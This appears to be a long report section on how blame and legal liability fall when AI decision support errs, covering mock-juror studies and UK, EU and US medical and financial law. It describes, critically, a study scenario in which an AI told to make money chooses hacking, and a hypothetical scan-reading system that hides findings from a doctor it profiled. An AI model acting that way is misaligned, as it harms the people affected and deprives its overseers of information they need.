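A patient or client usually deals with a person and never sees the software. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied people in that position. Their 157 participants played students who were choosing courses with a human adviser and could not check the adviser's work. In half of the versions, the adviser at first missed that a course was invalid. Then the adviser found the error by consulting a rule book, the adviser asked an AI to check the schedule, or an AI stepped in automatically. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule.

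After an adviser made an error, participants trusted that adviser less and were less willing to use them again. They did not trust the AI more for catching the error. Whether the adviser called on the AI or it intervened automatically made no significant difference, although the loss of trust tended to be smallest when it intervened automatically.

The study measured trust, and its authors acknowledge that they inferred the judgements of responsibility. Lower trust in the adviser may also have been reasonable, since the mistake was evidence of how good the adviser was. Because the AI was always right, the experiment can't show what happens when both are wrong. Still, if people judge doctors in the same way, Ames's patient will think less of her when he learns that Byrne and the software caught the bleed, and he will have no reason to ask why the same software didn't help her.

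### Splitting blame between a person, an AI and a developer

Observers who do know what the software did may divide the blame differently. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in the UK and the US about a theft from hacked bank accounts. The scenarios varied in who gave the instruction, who carried it out and who thought of hacking. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100.

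| What happened | Human's blame | AI's blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The human told the AI to hack accounts, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI told the human to hack accounts, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

In decision support the human acts last, so the bottom two rows are the closest match, although the second row also resembles an adaptive system in that the AI pursues a general goal by means nobody picked for it. In the bottom two rows, a detailed instruction from the AI raised its blame from 26 to 57 but lowered the human's only from 94 to 87. People who follow a machine's precise advice may therefore keep most of the blame. Doctors who follow medical advice might be blamed less than these imagined hackers, who committed a crime that any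 decent person would have refused to commit.

How much people blamed the user also depended on how many other parties the story mentioned. In one experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped the security tests. Participants then blamed the user less, even though the user in this version also left the AI unsupervised, and they blamed the AI about as much as before. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado kept the user's conduct the same but described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that acted on its instructions. The user's blame fell from 50 to 28.

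This developer had clearly done something wrong, whereas participants in the drone experiment knew of no particular fault by the developer there. That may explain why the developer mattered in only one of the experiments. If so, how much people blame Ames will depend partly on whether anyone can tell the jury who wrote the rule and what they knew about it.

Blaming software also does little for a patient who needs money, because software cannot pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after they lose the option of blaming the AI. It uses the term "blame leakage" for the blame that may then shift to the remaining parties. It also cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected developers to pay more.

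Researchers disagree about whether advice from a machine relieves the person who follows it of more responsibility than advice from a human does. Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri (2019), in *Following wrong suggestions*, found that people felt less responsible for a bad choice when a machine had suggested it than when a human expert had. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that slightly more responsibility shifted to human advisers than to AI ones, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7 when the advice was to be selfish. That difference is tiny, and this study measured the adviser's responsibility, while the 2019 study measured the person's own.

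### What to expect when the advice is personalised

A search found no experiments that varied whether decision support adapted to its user and then measured blame. The closest research comes from marketing. *When AI-based services fail* (Huang and Philp, 2021) compared bad recommendations from an AI that had learned from a customer's past behaviour with bad recommendations from a human employee. Customers blamed the firm equally in both cases but were less willing to complain to others about the AI. The researchers think this is because customers felt connected to a system that reflected their own tastes, so criticising it felt a little like criticising themselves. Because the study compared an AI with a human, it cannot show how much of the difference in willingness to complain was due to personalisation.

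If the same thing happens in finance, a provider of personalised advice could receive fewer complaints even though its customers blame it no less. Customers may also blame themselves more if they know what the advice was based on. Weidig studied notices that tell customers whether a recommendation rests on their own data or on that of similar customers. The notices are meant to make customers attribute more of the result to themselves, which helps sales while results are good. An investor who has read that a portfolio "reflects your choices" may find it harder to blame the app when the portfolio loses money, even if the app used her profile only to choose which arguments to give her.

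The prediction could also fail in the other direction. A system that claims to know a user well gives her a reason to think it should have foreseen the problem, and on Malle's model she would then blame it more. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people felt more influenced by tailored arguments than by untailored ones, and someone who feels swayed by an adviser may resent the adviser when the advice turns out badly. Her relationship with the system might matter too. Huang (2021) reports experiments in which people who saw an AI as a partner explained its failures more generously than people who saw it as a servant, but were less inclined to use it again.

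The investor may not know what to blame. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval game with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. The effects of a decision became clear only several moves later. Players who did badly often blamed the wrong adviser and then changed decisions that had little to do with the loss. The study was small and its players were not investors, but the cause of a loss would be harder to find after a year of market movements than after a seven-minute game.

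If nobody mentions the hidden finding, Ames's patient and the jury will probably blame her for an ordinary miss. If the jury learns that a rule removed the mark from her screen, and who wrote that rule, the experiments on hacking suggest that they will blame her less. But the rule removed the mark because the software had classed her as prone to accept wrong advice. Jurors might take that label as evidence that she is careless, and blame her more than if they had never heard of it.

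Researchers could test this by giving mock jurors four versions of Ames's case. The first would say that every doctor had the same screen. The second would say that the software hid the finding from Ames without her knowledge, and the third would add why it did so. The fourth would say that she had known about the rule. Researchers would need to ask separately about Ames, the hospital and the provider, and about who should pay. They would need about 75 jurors for each version to detect a difference as large as the one between a single and a double reading.

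## Liability in medicine

Mock jurors can divide blame between Dr Ames, her hospital and the software's provider however they like. A court deciding whether anyone must compensate her patient has less freedom, because the patient has to bring a recognised kind of claim and prove each part of it. The two main kinds are negligence, which requires carelessness, and strict product liability, which requires a defective product, whether or not anyone was careless.

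The basic rules of both are well established, but their application to software that supports two doctors differently is not. Phillips (2026), in *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, points out that England has no body of case law on negligence and any kind of medical AI. Every conclusion about Ames below is therefore an inference from general rules.

### What the patient has to prove

Suppose that Ames works for an NHS hospital in England. To succeed in negligence, her patient must prove that someone owed him a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused his brain damage. Doctors and hospitals clearly owe their patients a duty. Under the 1957 case of *Bolam*, a doctor did not breach that duty if a responsible body of doctors would have supported what she did. Under the later case of *Bolitho*, that body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. To prove causation, the patient must show that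 proper care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the harm.

In a product liability case, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. The manufacturer can lose even if its engineers did everything a careful engineer would do.

On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a Legal Statement on how the law of England and Wales applies to harm caused by AI. The taskforce is an initiative to clarify the law on new technologies, supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by a senior judge (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, but it may influence them. Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and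 digital securities.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with most harm from AI. AI has no legal personality, so a patient cannot sue the software. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the care expected of a professional is "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". Ames's screen was part of her situation, so a court should compare her with a careful doctor who saw the same blank screen, not with Dr Byrne, who saw a mark.

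Courts rely on expert witnesses to describe what a reasonable doctor would have done, but an expert who uses the same software may have a different profile and be used to seeing more on the screen. She would also know from the lawsuit that the scan contains a bleed. A fairer test would be to mix the scan with others, remove the marks and see how many competent doctors miss the bleed.

Under product liability, a court would instead have to decide whether the support Ames received was as safe as people are entitled to expect, regardless of how careful she was.

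### The "liability sink"

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the doctor to a heat sink, the part of a machine that draws off unwanted heat. She absorbs the liability for a recommendation although she had no part in producing it and cannot fully understand it. (Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself under competing interests as "a potential liability sink".)

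One explanation for why patients sue the doctor rather than the AI's developer has more to do with tactics than with fairness. In a product liability claim against the developer, the patient has to find and prove a defect in an opaque system, which takes expensive experts. A claim over the doctor's mistake requires less evidence and a shorter chain of causation. The doctor's employer is also vicariously liable, meaning that it must pay for an employee's negligence at work, so the patient gets a defendant with money.

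In June 2026, Medical Protection, a membership organisation that helps doctors with negligence claims, took up the argument in *Closing the AI liability gap*. It says that doctors may face a negligence claim whether they reject good AI advice or follow bad advice. In one of its two invented cases, which closely resembles Ames's, an AI system screens a chest X-ray and highlights nothing. The radiologist, reassured, reports no significant abnormality, and six months later the patient has incurable lung cancer. Medical Protection thinks that the developer and the radiologist should both be liable, but fears that under current UK law the radiologist could be liable alone. It wants Parliament to class AI systems as products subject to strict liability.

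Phillips replies that negligence is flexible enough to reach the hospital and the manufacturer too. A court can ask whether the hospital's procurement team assessed and monitored the tool properly, and whether the manufacturer made inaccurate claims about it, and can find both at fault. The taskforce's statement supports her. According to the summary in *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. Phillips concedes that this flexibility makes the law less predictable, because nobody yet knows what standard the courts will apply.

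The two sides disagree less about the law than about who will be sued, and on that point Medical Protection has the stronger argument. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS in England, published its AI *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* alongside a national report in September 2026. The guidance considers claims far more likely against the organisation that treated the patient than against a developer. A flexible rule on sharing fault does little to help a doctor if the patient has no reason to sue anyone else.

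But doctors will often not pay the damages themselves. NHS Resolution's schemes cover negligence claims over the treatment of NHS patients, even if a member of staff used AI in a way the hospital had not approved. Doctors in private practice, who arrange their own cover, are more exposed. For NHS employees, the "sink" mostly means being found at fault rather than having to pay. Lawton and colleagues note that vicarious liability requires a finding that the employee was negligent, and that doctors often suffer badly after a patient is harmed, even when the organisation was responsible.

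The hospital also has its own duty, which it cannot delegate to a supplier. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust that uses a diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool. The trust can try to recover money from the developer, through a contract or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. Lawton and colleagues warn that developers may have excluded such claims in their contracts.

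The bind that Medical Protection describes applies to a doctor who saw advice and could follow or reject it, but Ames could do neither. A white paper that Medical Protection supported in 2025 recommends that AI tools give doctors information instead of recommendations until the law changes. Ames's software already marked possible bleeds and left the diagnosis to her, but it did not show her the information that mattered.

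### Was Ames negligent?

Ames missed a bleed that was visible on the scan, but that alone does not make her negligent. If responsible colleagues would miss about as many such bleeds under the same conditions, she probably met the standard of care.

Her defence would be weaker if she had relied on the blank screen instead of reading the scan herself. NHS Resolution tells clinicians always to check an AI result before making a clinical decision, and expects disputes over whether they applied their own judgement. A screen without marks is also an AI result, so the same advice applies. The hidden finding would not excuse her if the viewing software's records showed that she had spent four seconds on the scan.

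The taskforce also treats a poor understanding of an AI tool as evidence against the professional who uses it. On a strict reading, this counts against Ames, who did not know that her software hid findings. But she could not have learned this from the screen or the manual, and it would be strange to hold her negligent for believing the manual.

### Was the hospital at fault for enabling the rule?

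If Ames took reasonable care, the hospital cannot be vicariously liable for her, but it may have been negligent itself. The patient could argue that the hospital should never have enabled the rule, or should have told Ames about it.

On the first point, the hospital could call experts who favour hiding doubtful findings from doctors who accept too many of them. The rule reduced Ames's total errors but raised her missed bleeds from two to eight. The hospital would have to explain why it accepted a rule that gives a missed bleed no more weight than a false alarm. If the hospital had never considered that weighting, its experts' opinion might not withstand logical analysis.

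The taskforce's comments on failing to use AI could also help the patient. Clyde & Co report its example of a radiologist who might be criticised for not using a system that is good at finding tumours. A hospital that pays for such a system but hides part of its output from some doctors might face similar criticism, although the taskforce did not discuss this.

On the second point, it is hard to think of a good reason for keeping the rule secret. Failing to disclose it is the easiest failure to prove, but it may be the hardest to connect to the harm. The patient would have to show that Ames would probably have caught the bleed if she had known that findings were missing. The hospital could reply that telling her would have changed nothing, and cite the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which telling clinicians that the AI was deferring to them did not prevent missed treatments.

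Causation is easier to prove if the complaint is that the hospital enabled the rule at all. On the invented figures, there is a 75% chance that the rule caused Ames to miss this bleed. Because that is more than half, English law treats causation as proved and awards full compensation, not three-quarters of it. If she would have missed four or more such bleeds even with the marks, instead of two, the chance would be 50% or less, and this part of the claim would fail.

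The software's user profile classed Ames as prone to accept its suggestions, so she would probably have accepted this one. The hospital hid the mark because of that classification, which is also evidence that showing the mark would have spared the patient harm. The patient still has to prove that treatment a night earlier would probably have prevented the brain damage. If earlier treatment would have helped only 40% of such patients, his claim fails.

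Mandagere reports the taskforce's view that expert evidence from experiments can sometimes fill gaps in the facts. For example, an expert could run the scan through the software twice, once with Ames's profile as it stood that night and once without. If nobody had kept the profile, this would be impossible. A court may then interpret the evidence in the patient's favour, provided that the defendant had a duty to record the missing facts.

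If Ames read carelessly and the hospital was careless too, neither can necessarily escape liability by blaming the other. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts cannot apply the "material contribution" rule to AI. Under this rule, a defendant can be liable for contributing significantly to damage that several wrongdoers caused together, even if nobody can show that the damage would have been avoided without that defendant's part.

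### The provider's position in negligence

The provider's duty to the patient is less certain than the hospital's, but this case fits the taskforce's three conditions well. The provider should have known that some hidden findings would be real bleeds, that a radiologist would struggle to notice that a mark was missing, and that a missed bleed can cause brain damage.

Mondaq's *AI Liability* lists among the taskforce's more surprising conclusions that supplying software updates after a sale could support a duty of care. If so, a provider that keeps adjusting the support each doctor receives would seem to have at least as close a connection to that doctor's patients as one that only supplies updates, though the taskforce did not go that far.

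The provider could reply that the software learned Ames's label by itself. According to Mandagere, the taskforce expects courts in machine learning cases to look at the data that developers supplied and how they tested the results. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could hardly have predicted how the system went wrong. That defence is weak here, because the rule was meant to hide uncertain findings from doctors with this label. It might work for a bizarre failure, such as software that stopped marking bleeds for doctors whose names began with A.

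A clear warning to the hospital would help the provider most. If the provider had given the hospital Ames's real detection rate and told it to share the rate with her, the provider could fairly say that the hospital had failed to do so.

Negligence law leaves a gap that affects patients more than doctors. If everyone took reasonable care and the software was still wrong, a patient's negligence claim fails, and the patient would need a claim that does not depend on fault.

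### Product liability in Great Britain

In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but software supplied on its own does not clearly meet the Act's definition of a product. Clyde & Co think the Act may not cover a chatbot used by a clinician but might cover radiology equipment with built-in AI. Whether Ames's patient has a claim under the Act could therefore depend on whether the hospital had bought the software as part of a scanner or downloaded it.

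A further obstacle, Lawton and colleagues explain, is that courts judge whether a product was already defective when the manufacturer supplied it, so what it learned afterwards does not count. The software labelled Ames after the hospital bought it, so her patient would do better to argue that the defect was the rule for how the software responds to doctors with that label, which was there from the start.

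On 8 October 2026, the Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on product liability that runs until 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* page lists proposals to treat software and AI systems as products and to help claimants with exceptional difficulties of proof. In those cases, according to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the defendant would choose between accepting the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% of the full amount, and taking on the burden of disproving it. A provider facing a £1 million claim might rather pay about £500,000 than explain in court how it profiled a doctor. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would still have to act.

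### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring Directive 2024/2853 into national law. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and its rules are also due to apply in Northern Ireland. The Directive deals only with defective products, so claims for a doctor's carelessness still depend on each country's law. For this reason, *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), by the National Ethics Councils of Portugal, Spain and Italy, has a separate section on liability in each country.

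Now suppose that Ames works in an EU hospital and the provider first sold the software in 2027. Under Article 4, software is a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) adds that this is true however the software is supplied, including as a cloud service. The patient would therefore not need to show that the software was built into a scanner.

He would need to show that it was less safe than a person is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider, and several of them matter here:

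- the product's instructions, which gave Ames the wrong detection rate;
- its reasonably foreseeable use, which includes use by doctors who assume that their colleagues see the same marks;
- the effect of its ability to continue learning after the sale;
- for a product meant to prevent damage, any failure to do so.

The provider could correctly answer that no detector finds every bleed. In the invented figures, the software misses 10 of the 100 bleeds, and missing one of those would not by itself make it defective. But the software had found this bleed, and one of its settings kept the finding from the doctor.

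An average over all users could hide the problem. Suppose ten doctors read equal numbers of scans, and two of them have Ames's label. The software shows those two 70% of bleeds and the other eight 90%, so the average is 86%, which may look acceptable. But a patient does not choose which doctor reads his scan, and the software's better performance for other doctors does not help him. A court should therefore consider the support that his own doctor received. The Directive has no explicit rule on support that varies by user, so this is an argument, not settled law.

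### Learning after the sale

The Directive largely removes the excuse available to Matthias's lift manufacturer, that its machine had changed its own settings since the sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) rules out this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, that remained within the manufacturer's control. Recital 32, in the Directive's explanatory introduction, states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

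Control may be disputed in Ames's case. If the provider runs the software as a cloud service and can change the rule at any time, it clearly keeps control. If the hospital runs its own copy and the provider has no access, the patient would do better to argue, as in Great Britain, that the rule itself was defective from the start.

The provider also gains little by blaming Ames or her hospital. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person. The patient could recover full damages from the provider, which could then seek a share from the hospital under national law.

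### Getting the evidence

Article 9 lets a court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, but only once the claimant has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible. A patient can hardly present facts about a finding that the software hid from his own doctor. Ames's patient would have to suspect that the screens differed before he could ask about them. He might learn that they did if Byrne mentioned the mark to Ames, but at a hospital with no second reader he might never find out.

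Once the claimant has a plausible case, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the provider fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce, if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. If the claimant proves a defect and the injury is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

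The last of these aids is probably the most useful for adaptive software. The court must presume a defect or a causal link if the patient shows that it is likely and technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove after disclosure. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that Ames overlooked similar bleeds just as often when the software marked them.

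### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, but it does not itself entitle patients to compensation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stay aware that they may tend to rely on it too much (automation bias).

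Article 14 is about equipping overseers to notice their own tendency toward automation bias. The provider of Ames's software might claim that it dealt with this bias by hiding doubtful findings, but Ames did not know that the software had detected such a tendency in her. She also could not interpret a blank screen correctly without knowing what it left out, or override a decision to hide something she had never seen. A visible notice and a button to reveal the findings would fit the article much better, although no court has yet decided what the article requires of systems that adapt to their users.

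The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the triage of emergency patients, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Software that looks for bleeding on brain scans would normally fall into the second group.

The later date also affects the patient's claim. If a court accepts that Article 14 is a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, it could presume a defect under the Product Liability Directive when that rule is breached. Between December 2026 and August 2028, the patient could bring a claim under the Directive but could not rely on this presumption.

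### When US decision support is not a medical device

In the United States, lawsuits over injured patients mostly fall under state law, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software it regulates as a medical device. Under a provision that Congress added in 2016, decision support for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals.
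2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

Ames's software fails the first condition because it analyses scans, so it is a device however well it explains its output. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests drugs could qualify for the exemption. A program that adapts to each doctor could also qualify, since none of the conditions mentions adaptation. The exemption covers only support for health professionals, so a chatbot that advises patients does not qualify.

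The fourth condition is the hardest to reconcile with adaptation. The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of how the software works, what data its developers used and how they validated it, along with the patient information behind a recommendation. Suppose a program finds three suitable drugs and shows a doctor only the one she usually accepts. She can confirm that the evidence for that drug is sound. But the program selected it partly because of her habits, and she cannot review that reason unless the program discloses it. On a natural reading, the program would fail the fourth condition. The FDA has not addressed this case directly.

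In the revised guidance, the FDA also said it does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This policy probably does not cover a program that chose one of three appropriate drugs to suit the doctor.

A provider can still be sued over a product that escapes device regulation. The claim may even be harder to defend against, because the provider cannot show that a regulator reviewed the product.

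### Whether a change plan can cover adaptation to each doctor

Manufacturers normally need new FDA authorisation before significantly changing a device. A predetermined change control plan lets them get some changes authorised in advance. The plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

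Software can adapt to its users without changing in this sense. If the provider had submitted both displays and the rule for choosing between them, the device would arguably be working as authorised when it switched Ames from one to the other. A plan is needed when the rule itself changes, for instance when an algorithm learns to hide a new category of findings.

The FDA's guidance on these plans allows changes that differ between devices, for example because of the features of a hospital or of individual patients. It does not mention individual doctors. Nothing in it clearly excludes adapting a device to a particular doctor, but the manufacturer must be able to specify and test each change, which suits some kinds of adaptation better than others.

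A plan could probably cover a small set of displays, with limits on who may receive each one and a requirement to tell the doctor. The manufacturer could test each display on many doctors in advance, which it could not do for software that gradually develops a different display for everyone. If Ames finds about 90% of bleeds with one display, measuring that share to within five percentage points takes roughly 140 bleeds. If 5% of scans show a bleed, she would have to read about 2,800 scans, and the software might have changed again before she finished.

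Regulators in Britain are considering a similar approach. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that a commission advising the government reached its conclusions in September 2026. The commission found that adaptive devices will make it increasingly impractical to identify and check every change before a product goes on sale. It wants the medicines and devices regulator to authorise planned changes in advance, and contracts between manufacturers and hospitals to set out the risk controls each side promises. For software like Ames's, such a contract could specify who must tell doctors that their screens differ.

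## Duties and liability in finance

In many countries, an investment firm breaks the law if it recommends the same portfolio to a cautious pensioner and a wealthy thirty-year-old without checking that it suits them both. A hospital, by contrast, would struggle to defend software that recommended different drugs for the same patient to two doctors. Since the law requires investment firms to tailor their recommendations, a customer can hardly object just because a system adapted to her. Her complaint has to be about what it adapted. A recommendation tailored to her circumstances usually serves her, but the system may steer her if it tailors only the arguments for its recommendation.

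### Who must make sure that advice fits

In the European Union, the main rule is the suitability requirement in Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the directive on investment services. Before a firm recommends an investment, it must find out what the client knows about investing, how much she can afford to lose, what she wants to achieve and how much risk she will tolerate. The recommendation must then fit her answers. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, says this duty applies to every type of investment advice. Under Article 54 of the regulation that supplements the directive, a firm that uses an automated system remains fully responsible for assessing suitability. A bank therefore can't answer a complaint by blaming the company that wrote its software, though it may be able to recover money from that company under their contract.

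More than one product is usually suitable for a client. If she can afford to lose a fifth of her savings and won't need them for ten years, dozens of funds may suit her. Article 54 narrows the choice a little by also requiring the firm to consider whether an equivalent product would meet her needs, taking cost and complexity into account. A system could still favour whichever of the remaining funds earn the firm most.

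In the United States, the duty depends on who gives the advice. Investment advisers are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They owe their clients a duty of care, which includes giving advice in the client's best interest, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took the view in 2019 that an adviser and a client can agree on the scope of their relationship but cannot waive the fiduciary duty altogether. The same duty applies to automated and human advisers.

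Brokers, who earn money mainly from trades, have been subject to Regulation Best Interest since June 2020. Brokers who recommend an investment to a retail customer must reasonably believe that it is in her best interest, and must not put their own interests ahead of hers. The SEC can punish a broker who breaks the regulation, but the customer cannot sue under it. She usually has to take her claim to arbitration on other grounds, such as negligence.

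The UK kept the EU's suitability rules when it left and later added the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, asked Mills to examine how these rules apply to AI. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) notes that the Duty covers products, price, support and communication, and that firms must help customers make "effective, timely and properly informed decisions". Because the Duty covers communication, it applies more directly to a system's choice of arguments than the suitability rules do. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the firm to pay compensation.

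### Advice for groups

Only about 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice. The UK has created a service called targeted support to help some of the others. The FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) sets out the service, which took effect on 6 April 2026 (A&O Shearman, *FCA's new targeted support regime*). An authorised firm sorts customers into groups with similar characteristics and makes a recommendation designed for each group. For example, it might suggest a lower rate of withdrawal to people on course to exhaust their pensions early.

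A firm providing targeted support does not have to assess whether the recommendation suits each individual, but the Consumer Duty still applies to it, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA near-final rules on new targeted support for pensions* (2025) explains. The firm must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the support will leave the client in a better position than no support, according to the FCA statement quoted in Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025).

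The more of a customer's own details an adaptive system uses to choose a recommendation, the closer the firm comes to giving individual advice, which requires a full suitability assessment. If the system gave everyone in a group the same recommendation and tailored only the arguments for it, the firm could more plausibly say that it was still giving targeted support. The rules could therefore give firms an incentive to tailor how they persuade customers rather than which product they recommend. The Consumer Duty would limit such tailoring, but the FCA has no specific rule on it.

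### Three ways to get advice

An investor can get the same recommendation from a human adviser who uses adaptive software, an automated adviser or a general chatbot. The table describes the position in the UK.

| Source of the advice | Who must ensure that it suits her | Where she can turn if it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human adviser with adaptive software | The regulated firm | The firm, then the ombudsman or a court |
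| Automated adviser run by a regulated firm | The regulated firm | The firm, then the ombudsman or a court |
| General chatbot | Nobody, on the FCA's published view | Consumer law, or perhaps a claim in contract or negligence |

Suppose two advisers at a bank use software that ranks funds. The software has learned that one of them prefers funds from well-known companies, so it puts those at the top of her list. She recommends one that charges 1.2% a year. Her colleague, whose list starts with the cheapest suitable funds, would have recommended an equivalent fund that charges 0.3%. For a client who invests £50,000, the difference in fees is £450 in the first year.

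The more expensive fund may match the client's finances and attitude to risk, but the bank would struggle to show that it had properly considered the cheaper one. The bank couldn't avoid this problem by saying that the software only advised its staff, because ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on suitability* (2019) explicitly covers automated tools that professionals use as well as those that clients use. The bank also couldn't justify the ranking as tailoring, because the suitability rules concern the client's needs and the software had adapted to the adviser's habits.

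Many British financial firms now give their staff AI decision support, though it does not necessarily adapt to each person. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England in which 86% of 196 firms reported using AI. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support human decisions.

An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, deals with the client directly, so the firm has no human adviser who might notice that the client has misunderstood a question. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* use the term for systems that provide all or part of an investment service through a client-facing tool.

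On 19 October 2026, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. It proposed no new rules and repeated that firms using AI tools remain responsible for what happens to their customers, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). The FCA found that some firms had assumed their AI's output was clear without testing whether different groups understood it. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a better example, in which a firm kept a live list of signs of vulnerability that its chatbot used to identify customers who might need a human adviser. A less scrupulous firm could use the same signs to find customers who are easy to persuade.

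A firm can pass only some responsibility to the customer. Under MiFID II it may generally rely on what a client says about herself, so a client who invents a large income has a weak complaint if the firm recommends risky shares. But a firm may not rely on answers that it knows, or should know, are clearly wrong or out of date. As an adaptive system observes more of a client's behaviour, it becomes harder for the firm to justify relying on her questionnaire. If she ticked "comfortable with large losses" but has since sold everything after two small falls in the market, the firm has reason to ask her again.

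### A chatbot that knows the user's accounts

Hassans' *When The Chatbot Becomes The Adviser* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether to overpay a mortgage or add to a pension. If a regulated firm answered on the basis of her income, age and attitude to risk, it could well be giving advice, with duties to assess suitability, keep records and offer a route to redress. A general chatbot can give the same answer without any of these.

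British law regulates activities, whatever technology a company uses. A company needs authorisation to carry on a specified activity, such as advising on particular investments, "by way of business". Many questions about money fall outside this test. A chatbot that suggests spending no more than $450 a month on restaurants is not recommending an investment, however much it knows about the user. If it tells her to sell a particular fund and buy another because she will retire in five years, its answer looks much more like regulated advice.

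Even so, the FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026) disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, though he acknowledges legal complications. One is that a developer that set out to build a general assistant may not be advising on investments by way of business. That argument gets weaker when the developer adds a finance feature, invites users to connect their accounts and charges a subscription.

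CNA's *Financial services AI dangers highlighted by regulator's review* (2026) reports Mills's view that continuous and adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice. Nikhil Rathi, head of the FCA, told MPs in October 2026 that the boundary of regulation may eventually have to move, because tools that give general information rather than individual recommendations are currently unregulated. But a chatbot that knows a user's salary, debts and plans can give much more than general information.

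In the US, the Advisers Act covers those in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, with an exception for publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exception to investment newsletters, partly because they did not give readers individual advice. A chatbot's answers look less like a newsletter when they are based on one user's accounts. OpenAI says it is not a registered investment adviser, but that does not determine whether the law requires it to register. How the Act applies to a general chatbot is still unsettled.

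A provider's terms can greatly reduce how much a customer can recover. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 limited its total liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If a court enforced that limit, a customer who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240, even if bad advice had cost her $20,000. A US investment adviser has much less freedom to limit its liability by contract, because it cannot make clients waive its fiduciary duty.

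A British customer also has few remedies. She generally cannot take a complaint about unregulated advice to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Mills thinks consumer protection law may help in some cases. A negligence claim would be difficult, because English courts seldom award damages for purely financial loss unless the defendant took on responsibility for the advice, and a clear disclaimer suggests that it did not. Strict product liability would not help either. The EU's new directive covers injury and damage to property, so an injured patient may have a claim, but it does not cover a loss on an investment alone.

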